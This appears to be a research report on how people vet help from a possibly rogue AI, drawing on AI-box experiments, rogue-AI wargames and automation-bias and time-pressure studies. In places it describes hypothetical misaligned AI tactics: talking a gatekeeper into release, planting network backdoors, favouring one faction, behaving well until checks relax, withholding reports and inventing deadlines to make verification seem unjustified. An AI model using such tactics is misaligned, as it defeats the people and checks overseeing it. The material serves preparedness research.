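Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superhuman AI, began his AI-box experiments in 2002, more than twenty years before the Berkeley games. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer gatekeeper decided whether to let it out. They talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, but had to keep talking. Yudkowsky couldn't offer real money or trick the gatekeeper into typing the words that released the AI, because the decision had to be voluntary.

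Both gatekeepers in 2002 let him out. He later played three more games for stakes of thousands of dollars, winning one and losing two.

Yudkowsky's rules made it almost impossible to vet the AI's help. If the gatekeeper demanded a cure for cancer, Yudkowsky could say he had provided one, and both players had to treat it as real. If the gatekeeper wanted a week to think, Yudkowsky could announce that the week had passed. Because help always worked and delay had no consequences, the experiments tested whether a person could be talked into a decision with no way to investigate the AI's claims.

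Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to an offer of help, a threat or some argument about the experiment itself. The gatekeepers were also volunteers interested in the question, which makes them a poor guide to how a network engineer or a minister would react. Three releases in five games show little more than that a person playing the AI can sometimes win.

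### Can a person imitate a more capable AI?

A human player can't do what a superintelligence would do. Adler, who played the AI in his game, expected his plans to be worse than the AI's would be. A reader of *AI 2027* listed things that a cornered AI might try, such as planting a backdoor in the company's network or giving more help to the faction it preferred. One of the organisers replied that none of this had happened in their wargames, and that the players' lack of imagination might be the reason.

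Responders who vet advice one piece at a time could miss an AI that helps one faction more than another, because each piece could be correct. They would have to compare the help that different people had received. If no AI player has tried favoring a faction, the exercises can't show whether anyone would notice.

It is unclear which way the human player's limits bias the results. A real AI might argue better than any player, and people would then be more likely to accept its help than these games suggest. Mowshowitz expects this because an AI could start from the methods of the best human persuaders, rehearse a conversation many times and never lose its temper. Others at the conference told him that humans were already close to the limit of persuasion. If they are right, a game that gives its AI superhuman powers of persuasion overstates how easily people are won over. The exercise can't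 settle the disagreement because its results depend on how persuasive the AI is assumed to be. Mowshowitz noticed that the timing of such abilities had a large effect on the game.

A person playing the AI also can't produce a thousand lines of working code or a week of network logs during a 30-minute round. With nothing to open, run or compare, the other players can't make most of the checks the electricity company could make on its list of servers. They can only ask questions and judge the answers. Using a real model as the AI player would partly solve this problem.

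The game also compresses time. If a round covers three months, each minute at the table represents about three days. A president who accepts an offer after two minutes of discussion has had almost a week in the story, which is long enough for an expert to run some tests. Quick acceptance in the game is therefore weak evidence that a president would skip the checks in a real emergency.

The organisers of the Berkeley games told players to do what the real person or organisation would do. Mowshowitz says he didn't focus more on alignment because he didn't think Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would have. The player who handed over the military as president was also predicting what a politician would do, and that prediction could be wrong. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players had trouble switching between a Democratic president and a Republican one.

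Players in an exercise about dangerous AI are also watching for betrayal, which should make them more careful than an engineer using a familiar software assistant. Even so, both Berkeley groups relied on AIs they had reason to doubt, though they may have done so because they thought the people they were portraying would.

LessWrong readers have also objected that the exercise has too few AIs, since in reality there might be millions of copies with different instructions and goals. An organiser answered that computing power is very unevenly distributed. In the game they were discussing, the five largest groups of AIs controlled something like 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so the game could reasonably focus on a handful. Responders in such a world who wanted a second opinion would have few capable AIs to ask, and most of those would belong to a company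 or government with its own interest in the crisis.

The organisers value the exercise mainly as preparation. The description of Win-Win's podcast episode with Kokotajlo, *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, calls tabletop wargames one of the best ways to prepare for superintelligence and says many of the games end with one person taking over the world. In those endings, an AI could be perfectly obedient and still endanger everyone except the person it obeys, so responders would need to ask who controls the AI as well as whether it follows orders.

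The organisers don't appear to have published how often an AI player offered help, how often anyone checked it or how often it was harmful. Players also tend to write about memorable games, so they are probably less likely to describe one in which a team tested an AI's advice and found it sound. Different players might also behave differently. Mowshowitz had heard of only one game with people who resembled national security professionals, and its outcome was apparently rather hopeful.

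## How do national security staff treat an AI adviser during a game?

Some recent games give the players a working language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, instead of having a person speak for the AI. The organisers can read the chat logs afterwards to see what each player asked.

### The Snow Globe game

In April 2025, the CIA's digital innovation directorate and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, ran a wargame for six players, each with an AI assistant. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes the game and its platform, Snow Globe, which uses language models to play open-ended wargames. The players worked with their assistants and with each other on a strategic response to a geopolitical crisis. The aim was to learn how intelligence officers might work with AI, though the article doesn't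 give the players' jobs.

Each player chose an assistant with one of six personalities, including a Pacifist that preferred the least aggressive option and an Aggressor that preferred the most aggressive one. The players asked their assistants to explain the scenario, look up facts, compare courses of action and draft recommendations. All six players used their assistants often and were generally receptive to the advice.

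Only one player explicitly asked the assistant to share its sources and show its reasoning. This player had far more practice writing prompts than the others, varied the prompts more, and worked harder to refine the answers. Brennan and colleagues take this as a sign that officers will use AI differently as their digital skills improve.

One player is too few to establish that. The article also doesn't report what the player did with the reply, which matters because a language model can invent a source. The other five may have checked in ways that wouldn't appear in the chat logs, such as asking a teammate whether a claim sounded right.

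In the survey after the game, players gave the experience an average of 4.25 out of 5. Three-quarters said the assistant had helped them or their team achieve their goals, and the same share said it had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. The number of respondents can't have been six, because three-quarters of six is four and a half. Four respondents, with three making up each three-quarters share, would fit all the published figures, since four whole-number ratings that add up to 17 average 4.25.

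All the respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". If there were four respondents, two of the six players did not answer, and they may have been less satisfied. The answers also record only an impression, since nobody appears to have compared the assistants' claims with the facts. For much of the game there were no facts to check, because the countries in the scenario had fictionalised names and the model made up plausible details about them. Brennan and colleagues call this kind of invention "actually a benefit" in a wargame. It helps to tell a story, and accepting invented details was part of playing the game properly, but a responder to a real incident who accepted an invented list of infected servers would be making a serious mistake.

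Players could still get some real facts. One asked the Tactician, a personality that focused on immediate problems, about Ukraine, and the answer concentrated on Ukraine's immediate role. That slant was deliberate, and the player could have expected it. In other tests, the organisers found an unintended slant in a small model, Mistral 7B, which often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned personality should have made it do otherwise. A player who checked each fact could still miss a slant like this, because it affects which options the assistant offers.

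Bad experiences with an assistant can also put people off. In a trial before the main game, several players tried to use Mistral 7B to look up current events, which it couldn't do reliably, and some became frustrated and thought less of the whole platform. The organisers switched to a larger model, GPT-4o, and gave players a guide with sample prompts. Players in the April game therefore had an unsabotaged assistant that the organisers had chosen and improved for them. Their receptiveness may have been reasonable, but it doesn't show how they would have treated an assistant whose loyalty was unknown.

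### An AI on the other side

Players seem to care more about an AI's reasons when it is playing their opponent. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game in which 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced a Russia run by ChatGPT. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the players struggled to interpret Russia's intentions because the AI didn't properly explain its choices. Some also said its fast replies put them under constant pressure.

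At one point, the AI made up a legal framework to justify Russia's presence in disputed Arctic waters. The players argued over how to challenge the claim, which had no real legal basis but sounded plausible enough to complicate NATO's public messaging.

The players were responding to a claim by Russia, and they would probably have questioned the same claim from a human playing Russia, so their reaction doesn't show that people question an AI once they regard it as hostile. Their complaint about missing reasons was also about realism, since judging an adversary's intentions is central to a real crisis. No AI advised them during the game, so they never had to decide whether to follow an AI's advice.

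### Telling experts how accurate an AI is

Responders who can't test an AI themselves may have to rely on someone else's figure for its accuracy. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a wargame that varied this figure. Its 214 players, in 48 teams, had backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia. They acted as deputy cabinet officials advising the US president during a standoff with China near the Taiwan Strait.

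Their main decision was how to use a new AI system that defended a group of American warships. They could let it choose targets and fire, let it choose targets while a human decided whether to fire, or leave both decisions to humans. In the briefing, the organisers told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in testing, and told others 95–99%. The organisers also varied how well the crew had been trained to use it.

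Neither difference had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. This is surprising, because a system that is wrong up to 30% of the time could easily fire on a fishing boat, and the president had said that avoiding escalation was a priority.

The players may have neglected the figure, but there are other explanations. If the organisers split the teams evenly, only about 24 saw each figure, so the game could have missed a moderate effect. Each team also saw just one figure and had nothing to compare it with. Every team learned from the briefing that the system had passed all its required tests, so players may have assumed that somebody else had already vetted it. Some teams may also have wanted a human to make the final decision, however accurate the AI was.

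In the second half of the game, the president had used the system whatever the teams had advised, and it had killed Chinese militia members. The teams learned that it hadn't performed as intended, but they were now choosing how to respond to China, not how to use the AI. The game therefore can't show whether a failure made them more careful with it.

The AI in this game was a weapon rather than an adviser, and the teams couldn't question it or test it themselves. The result is still relevant to vetting because a warning about reliability is only useful if it changes what people do. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports a similar lack of effect in CSIS's randomised crisis games. Those games varied how much AI a rival power used, which made no observable difference to the players' strategy. They are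 weaker evidence about vetting because the AI belonged to the other side.

### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

The largest body of evidence on experience with AI comes from a survey experiment on the general public, not from a game. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including Russia, China, the United States and several US allies.

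The respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a short time limit and a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and the adviser was randomly described as extensively tested or still in testing.

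Horowitz and Kahn also measured each person's background in AI. They combined knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (how much the person had heard or read about AI) and experience (such as programming or using AI applications). They then estimated how likely people were to change their answer after advice from an AI:

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
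| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI were the most likely to follow the AI, and those with the most background were generally the least likely. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginners knowing enough to be impressed by AI but too little to recognise its limits. If they are right, a short introduction to AI tools could make responders less careful than no introduction.

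The curve shows how much people relied on the AI, but it can't by itself show whether they relied on it too much, because the AI was sometimes right and changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Its top end is also uncertain, since only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. Confidence also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got every round wrong.

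The experiment is less informative about how people check an AI's advice, because respondents couldn't ask for the AI's sources or call a colleague. They could only compare the advice with what they had seen of the aircraft. The survey also dates from 2022, so many people whose background counted as average then would probably count as beginners now.

### Officer cadets on the same task

A follow-up survey, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

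The cadets were less easily misled than the public. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

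The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. The expert teams in the Taiwan game, by contrast, didn't respond to the accuracy figure. The cadets may have responded to the description because each of them did ten rounds and could see both versions, which made the difference obvious.

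Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups made the opposite error, rejecting correct advice from the AI, at about the same rate. Cadets did so in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust.

The number of trials casts doubt on this finding. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds in total, and an AI gave advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes roughly 519 rounds with advice. Since the AI was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadet in about half of those, or 260. But the analysis covers 516 trials. If it included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, many of the "rejections" were cadets keeping a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. The finding that cadets were harder to mislead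 is more reliable, because a cadet could switch to the AI's wrong answer only if it differed from their own.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They scored higher on every measure of AI background, but in the statistical model, background didn't predict who followed wrong advice. Military training could explain the difference, and so could the three years between the surveys, when people saw chatbots make mistakes. The cadets are students in their early twenties, so a colonel or an intelligence analyst may behave differently.

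The Snow Globe game and these studies give only modest support to the idea that experience with AI makes people check it more. The only direct observation of checking is one Snow Globe player's request for sources. The public survey found less reliance among the most knowledgeable respondents, and the cadet study found no separate effect of background. Practice at questioning an AI's answers may matter more than general familiarity with AI, but none of the studies separated the two.

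### Analysts who handle cyber incidents

An AI's list of infected machines would most likely go to staff in security operations centres, who watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Researchers have studied these staff mostly at work rather than in games. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review, describes a ten-month study of 45 analysts at one organisation, who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The largest group of queries, 31%, involved understanding, analysing or writing commands. The analysts mainly used the model to make sense of what they were seeing rather than to make high-stakes decisions.

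An analyst who asks what a suspicious command does and acts on the answer has relied on the AI, even if this use sounds cautious. The study measured how analysts used the model, not whether its answers were right or whether anyone checked them.

An AI's work needs checking even when the AI has no reason to mislead. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study in which 18 analysts received summaries of 50 real incidents. The summaries written entirely by AI often left out critical details or introduced errors. Those that analysts wrote with the AI's help could save effort and were easier to read. An analyst who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice an omission, just as the team at the electricity company could overlook the servers missing from its list.

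*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations. They said they used to worry mainly about false alarms. As they hand more work to language models, they worry more that staff will rely too much on the AI and miss attacks. The interviews record their concerns, and staff may behave differently during an incident.

There is also evidence of too little reliance. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study in which analysts seldom used a tool that explained its conclusions, and the tool didn't make them more accurate. Low use isn't necessarily a sign of distrust, though, because analysts may ignore a tool that is slow or doesn't suit their work.

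An organisation can also decide in advance when staff must check an AI's work. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulation in which a human first verified the work of an assistant called CyberAlly. The assistant later gained more freedom in handling phishing and alerts, and eventually some low-risk tasks under supervision. The early checks were worthwhile because the underlying model wrote fluently but made false assumptions about security events until the researchers trained it on relevant data. A deceptive AI could exploit this arrangement by behaving well until staff relaxed the checks.

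### Is too much reliance the bigger problem?

The evidence doesn't support a general claim that national security staff trust AI too much. The Snow Globe players were receptive to advice that may have been good, and the cadets usually resisted wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that people's tendency to over-rely on automated systems appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result, so a single rate of over-reliance would mean little.

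However, the experiments probably understate the danger of bad advice from a tool that responders already use. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, whereas such a tool would usually be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An assistant that had given good advice for months before a rogue AI took control of it would therefore be especially hard to catch.

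The aircraft task also couldn't measure how often an AI's failure to report a problem causes people to miss it, and a compromised assistant could do serious harm by withholding such reports.

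## Does a simulated deadline make people check less?

A simulated deadline sometimes makes people check less, but the evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. The aircraft task in the survey experiments gave everyone the same short time limit, so it couldn't show how the limit affected people's judgement. That would require comparing people doing the same task with more and less time, which the best-known simulations of people following faulty machines didn't do.

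Most of the experiments also count how often people followed wrong advice, which isn't quite the same as how often they failed to check it. A person can check carefully and still be fooled, or reject bad advice out of stubbornness without checking it.

### A robot that points away from the exit

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a faulty robot during a fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The 42 volunteers, most of them college students, didn't know what the research was about. Each followed a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled it twice. A hidden researcher steered the robot.

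While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was in a different direction and was marked with exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. The remaining volunteers took part in smaller studies of other failures. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

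Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) later reported in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that 40 of the 42 had followed the robot or stood by it. That count is generous, because someone who stands beside a robot hasn't necessarily accepted its directions. R&D World reported that Robinette counted three people who left by the marked exit, one more than the two left over in the later count.

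The participants could have quickly checked the robot's directions against the exit signs. But smoke filled the hallway they had entered through, so the robot's route may have looked safer, and following it wasn't obviously foolish.

The smoke and alarm added urgency, but the researchers didn't announce a deadline, and nobody faced the same choice without the alarm. Some participants may not have felt much urgency. According to Wagner and colleagues, several dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke without feeling in immediate danger. The experiment shows that people will follow a machine they have just seen fail, but not that they did so because they were short of time.

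In an earlier virtual-office experiment by the same research group, people became much less willing to follow a robot out of an emergency after it had taken them to a meeting by a roundabout route. Wagner and colleagues expected the same result in the real building but did not find it.

The group also ran online maze experiments, including those reported in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017). Participants could choose to have a robot guide them to the exit. In one version, they earned a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. In another, the researchers described the maze as an emergency and told participants they would survive only if they found the exit in time.

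At the start, people were 15.1% less likely to follow the robot in the emergency version than in the bonus version. They also abandoned a bad robot more quickly. After one failure, decisions to follow it fell by 50% in the emergency version and by 30% in the bonus version. Both versions showed a timer, so the comparison is between a survival story and a small payment, not between different amounts of time. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people stop thinking once they are told there is an emergency.

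### A false fire warning in the cockpit

The cockpit research is much older. For *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator whose automation sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes reported one that didn't exist. One false report was of an engine fire. Automation of that era could display a warning but couldn't answer questions about it, so a pilot who doubted the report had to check the other instruments.

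Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. However, pilots who felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This finding comes from an analysis after the fact, so it can't show that feeling accountable causes people to check. Pilots who are already careful may also be more likely to feel accountable.

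This is one of the few simulations to report on checking itself. It also shows that asking people afterwards what they checked can be unreliable, because pilots tended to "remember" expected signs that hadn't been there. A pilot who believed the fire message might sincerely report having confirmed it. Similarly, a player in a debrief after an exercise could recall looking at logs that nobody opened.

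A pilot who thinks an engine is on fire has reason to hurry. The experiment varied pilots' accountability but not how long they had to decide, so it can't show whether they would have checked more with more time.

Skitka later ran a study with 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, half of whom had an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who relied solely on the flight instruments. This study also compared having an aid with not having one, but it suggests that people can stop watching for problems once a machine appears to be doing it for them, whether or not they are in a hurry.

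### Random advice about drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people a robot adviser whose advice was random. The first experiment had 135 participants from a university, and the second had 423 online participants in the United States.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants were asked which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so they would take the task seriously.

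The robot disagreed with participants half the time, regardless of who was right. When it disagreed, participants switched to its answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. In the first experiment, 72.1% of their initial answers were right, but only 53.8% were right after the robot disagreed.

The images flashed by quickly, but the final image stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted, so nobody had to rush their decision. People can evidently rely heavily on bad advice even without a deadline.

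They also had little to check the robot against, since they couldn't replay the images and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, and its frequent disagreement was only a weak clue that something was wrong. The random robot disagreed in six of the 12 rounds, while a robot that was right as often as the average participant, and made its mistakes independently, would have disagreed in about five.

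Participants who switched had been less sure of their first answers than those who didn't, averaging 49% confidence against 66% in the first experiment. It makes sense to defer to a competent adviser when unsure. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and their mistake was believing this without good evidence.

People may be harder to sway on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a computer program could understand right and wrong. None of those with a robot adviser said they had followed it blindly, but few people would say that about themselves. Someone who distrusts a machine's moral judgment may still accept its factual claims without checking them.

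### Experiments that varied the time available

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) compared people with and without time pressure. Online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through logical rules on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also gave a reason that participants could check against the rules.

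Some participants saw the recommendation before they answered. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers. To create time pressure, the researchers showed a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. The countdown was a strong hint to hurry, but participants could keep working after it reached zero.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between periods with and without the timers. Those who saw the advice first did not follow wrong or inferior advice significantly more often under time pressure. But the comparison was flawed, because once people had worked under the timers, they kept up the faster pace after the timers disappeared.

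The second experiment therefore kept each of its 316 participants in one condition. This time, people who saw the advice first followed wrong or inferior advice 59% of the time under time pressure, compared with 41% without time pressure. This is the clearest evidence here that time pressure can make people rely more on bad advice.

But their extra reliance wasn't obviously a mistake. These participants cut their average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41, while their accuracy score fell only from 77% to 74%. People without an AI also sped up, and their score fell from 66% to 51%. Under pressure, people did much better with the AI than without it, even though it often gave inferior or wrong answers.

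The results for medical staff are more reassuring about checking, but less certain. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathologists and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each person judged 20 images without AI help and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, a countdown gave them 10 seconds per image.

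The AI was a real image-recognition program that did well on about half the images and made serious errors on many of the others. Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because that threshold matters for some genetic tests. They then looked for cases in which someone answered correctly alone but incorrectly after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI.

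Wrong advice overturned a correct answer in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each. But people relied more on the AI in general when there was a countdown. The researchers calculated how far each answer had moved from the person's first estimate towards the AI's. If a pathologist first estimated 20%, the AI estimated 40% and the pathologist then changed to 30%, the pathologist had moved halfway. The average rose from 49% of the distance without the countdown to 55% with it.

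| Experiment | Measure | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment, advice first | Followed wrong or inferior advice | 51% | 56% |
| First experiment, own answer first | Same | 37% | 42% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment, advice first | Same | 41% | 59% |
| Second experiment, own answer first | Same | 36% | 44% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct answer became wrong after wrong advice | 7% | 7% |
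| Rosbach and colleagues | Distance moved towards the AI's estimate | 49% | 55% |

The two statistically significant increases in the table are the one from 41% to 59% and the one from 49% to 55%.

Both figures are 7%, but with only 19 cases on each side, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 7% is also a share of all the estimates people made with the AI, including those in which the AI was right, so it understates how often people gave way when it was wrong. But some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because a person whose estimate was close to the 25% line could have crossed it by chance two weeks later.

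When wrong advice overturned a correct answer, the final estimate was off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes such errors more severe, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. Overall, the AI made the staff more accurate both with and without the countdown.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 28 people's answers, so their paper isn't a second test. They found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the person's own first estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure. Staff with more professional experience relied on it less. They note that moving about halfway towards advice is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own view. Responders can't assume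 that advice from a suspect system is well intentioned.

Other research on time pressure has found mixed effects. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw an AI's recommendation. Participants usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider, but having less time before their first answer had no consistent effect.

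A deadline may push people towards whatever is quickest, which would explain much of this evidence. The quickest thing is to accept the advice if it comes first, or to keep their own answer if they already have one. This explanation is incomplete, because reliance also rose slightly in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments when people answered first. None of the researchers designed their experiment to test the explanation.

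If the explanation is right, the effect of a deadline in a rogue-AI crisis would depend on how far responders had got on their own before the AI offered help. A deadline would make a team with no list of infected machines, like the players in Robot Insurgency, more likely to accept one from an AI. A team halfway through its own search might ignore the AI's list, even if the list was correct.

None of the machines in these experiments was a language model that people could question. Hurried people can also ask a language model to explain itself, as one player did in the Snow Globe game. A deadline might encourage this because it takes only seconds, but it is a weak check on a suspect system.

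### When is a check worth the delay?

Checking means giving something up, even when nobody's life is at risk. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) describes a study in which participants imagined going on holiday and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. They could call to check that the robot had fed the cat, but would then miss something more entertaining, such as a jungle trip. Not calling counted as overtrust in the study, but whether participants trusted the robot too much depends on how likely it was to fail, how much harm a missed feeding would do and what they would miss by calling.

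A simple rule makes this comparison explicit. Suppose responders can use an AI's help immediately or check it first. The check is worth its delay if:

**p × d × L > h × t**

Here, *p* is the chance that the help is harmful, *d* is the chance that the check catches the harm, and *L* is the loss if responders use harmful help. Each hour of delay causes harm *h*, and the check takes *t* hours.

The rule comes from comparing expected losses. If responders use the help at once, they expect to lose p × L. If they check first, they lose h × t through the delay, and they still lose L when the help is harmful and the check misses the problem. The check therefore prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, and it is worthwhile if this is greater than h × t.

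Suppose there is a 10% chance that the help is harmful, the check catches 60% of harmful help, and using harmful help would cause a loss of 1,000. These numbers are invented, and any unit works if all losses are measured in it. The check then prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 60. If the check takes four hours and each hour of delay causes a loss of 10, the total loss from delay is 40 and the check is worth doing. If each hour causes a loss of 20, the total is 80, and it is better to use the help unchecked. The loss from delay equals the loss prevented at 15 per hour.

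The rule ignores the possibility that a check leads responders to reject sound help, which can change whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose responders reject 5% of sound help after a check, and each rejection means a loss of 500. Since the help is sound 90% of the time, this adds 0.9 × 0.05 × 500 = 22.5 to the expected loss from checking. Even with delay at 10 an hour, the total expected loss is then 62.5, slightly more than the 60 that the check saves.

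The rule also assumes that every hour of delay does the same harm, which isn't true when there is a fixed deadline. At the electricity company in the earlier example, the rogue agents would reach the grid controls at 15:00. If they did little damage before then, waiting until 14:45 for the analyst's check did almost no harm, provided that the team could disconnect the servers in the remaining 15 minutes. Waiting until 15:05 would have been disastrous. A team facing a deadline should therefore ask which checks it can finish in time to act.

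A suspect system could distort several of these numbers. It might exaggerate the harm of delay to make a check seem unjustified, or design its help to pass the check it expects, which would lower *d*. If the AI offering help also supplied the deadline, responders may need to check the deadline first.

Responders won't know most of these values and will have to guess them under stress, but the rule is still useful for interpreting experiments. When each hour of delay does more harm, fewer checks are worth doing, even for a team that judges everything correctly. So if people check less under a deadline, that doesn't by itself prove poor judgement.

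The evidence would be stronger if people skipped a check that takes only seconds, or if they checked a suspect system's help no more than a trusted tool's. The staged evacuation comes closest to the first case, because participants needed only a moment to look for an exit sign, although the smoke gave them some reason to go the other way.

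## How often do exercises predict what people really do?

The experiments on deadlines, like rogue-AI exercises, put people in invented situations, so their results matter only if people would behave much the same way in a real crisis. Predictive validity is how closely behaviour in an exercise matches behaviour in the real situation it represents. Nobody appears to have measured it for exercises in which people vet an AI's help, so the nearest evidence comes from negotiations, disasters and wars.

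People who call an exercise useful may be making any of three claims:

- It predicts decisions. If most teams in a game accept an AI's list of infected servers unchecked, most real teams would too.
- It exposes missing plans. Players discover, for example, that nobody has the authority to disconnect the servers.
- It improves later performance. Staff who have practised checking an AI's help do it better in a real incident.

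The claim that exercises reveal gaps in preparation and the claim that they predict behavior need separate evidence. A team that finds during an exercise that it has no offline machine for testing code has found a real gap, even if its members would act quite differently in an emergency.

### Role-play as a forecast of real decisions

Two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, ran the most direct tests of whether role-play predicts decisions. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) compared three ways of predicting what the parties to six real conflicts had decided. The outcomes were known, but participants were unlikely to recognise the conflicts, which included a nurses' pay dispute. For each conflict, everyone chose from the same list of possible decisions.

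Some participants, mostly students, read the description and picked the most likely decision, a method Green called unaided judgement. He also sent the descriptions to experts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, and 21 of them made predictions. The remaining participants, again mostly students, acted out the conflict. Each player read a role, then the description, and met the others in character until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green treated the group's decision as its forecast.

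The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the people using unaided judgement 28%. Picking at random would have been right 27% of the time.

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and combined them with five of the original six. The role-players again did best:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
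|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company resists a takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers argue over investment in steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
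| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

This result surprised people. Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners what they expected, and the median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

With an average accuracy of 62%, a single role-play was wrong more than a third of the time. Combining the results of all the groups that played a conflict gave the right answer for seven of the eight conflicts. An exercise run once is therefore much weaker evidence of what people will decide than one run ten times with different players.

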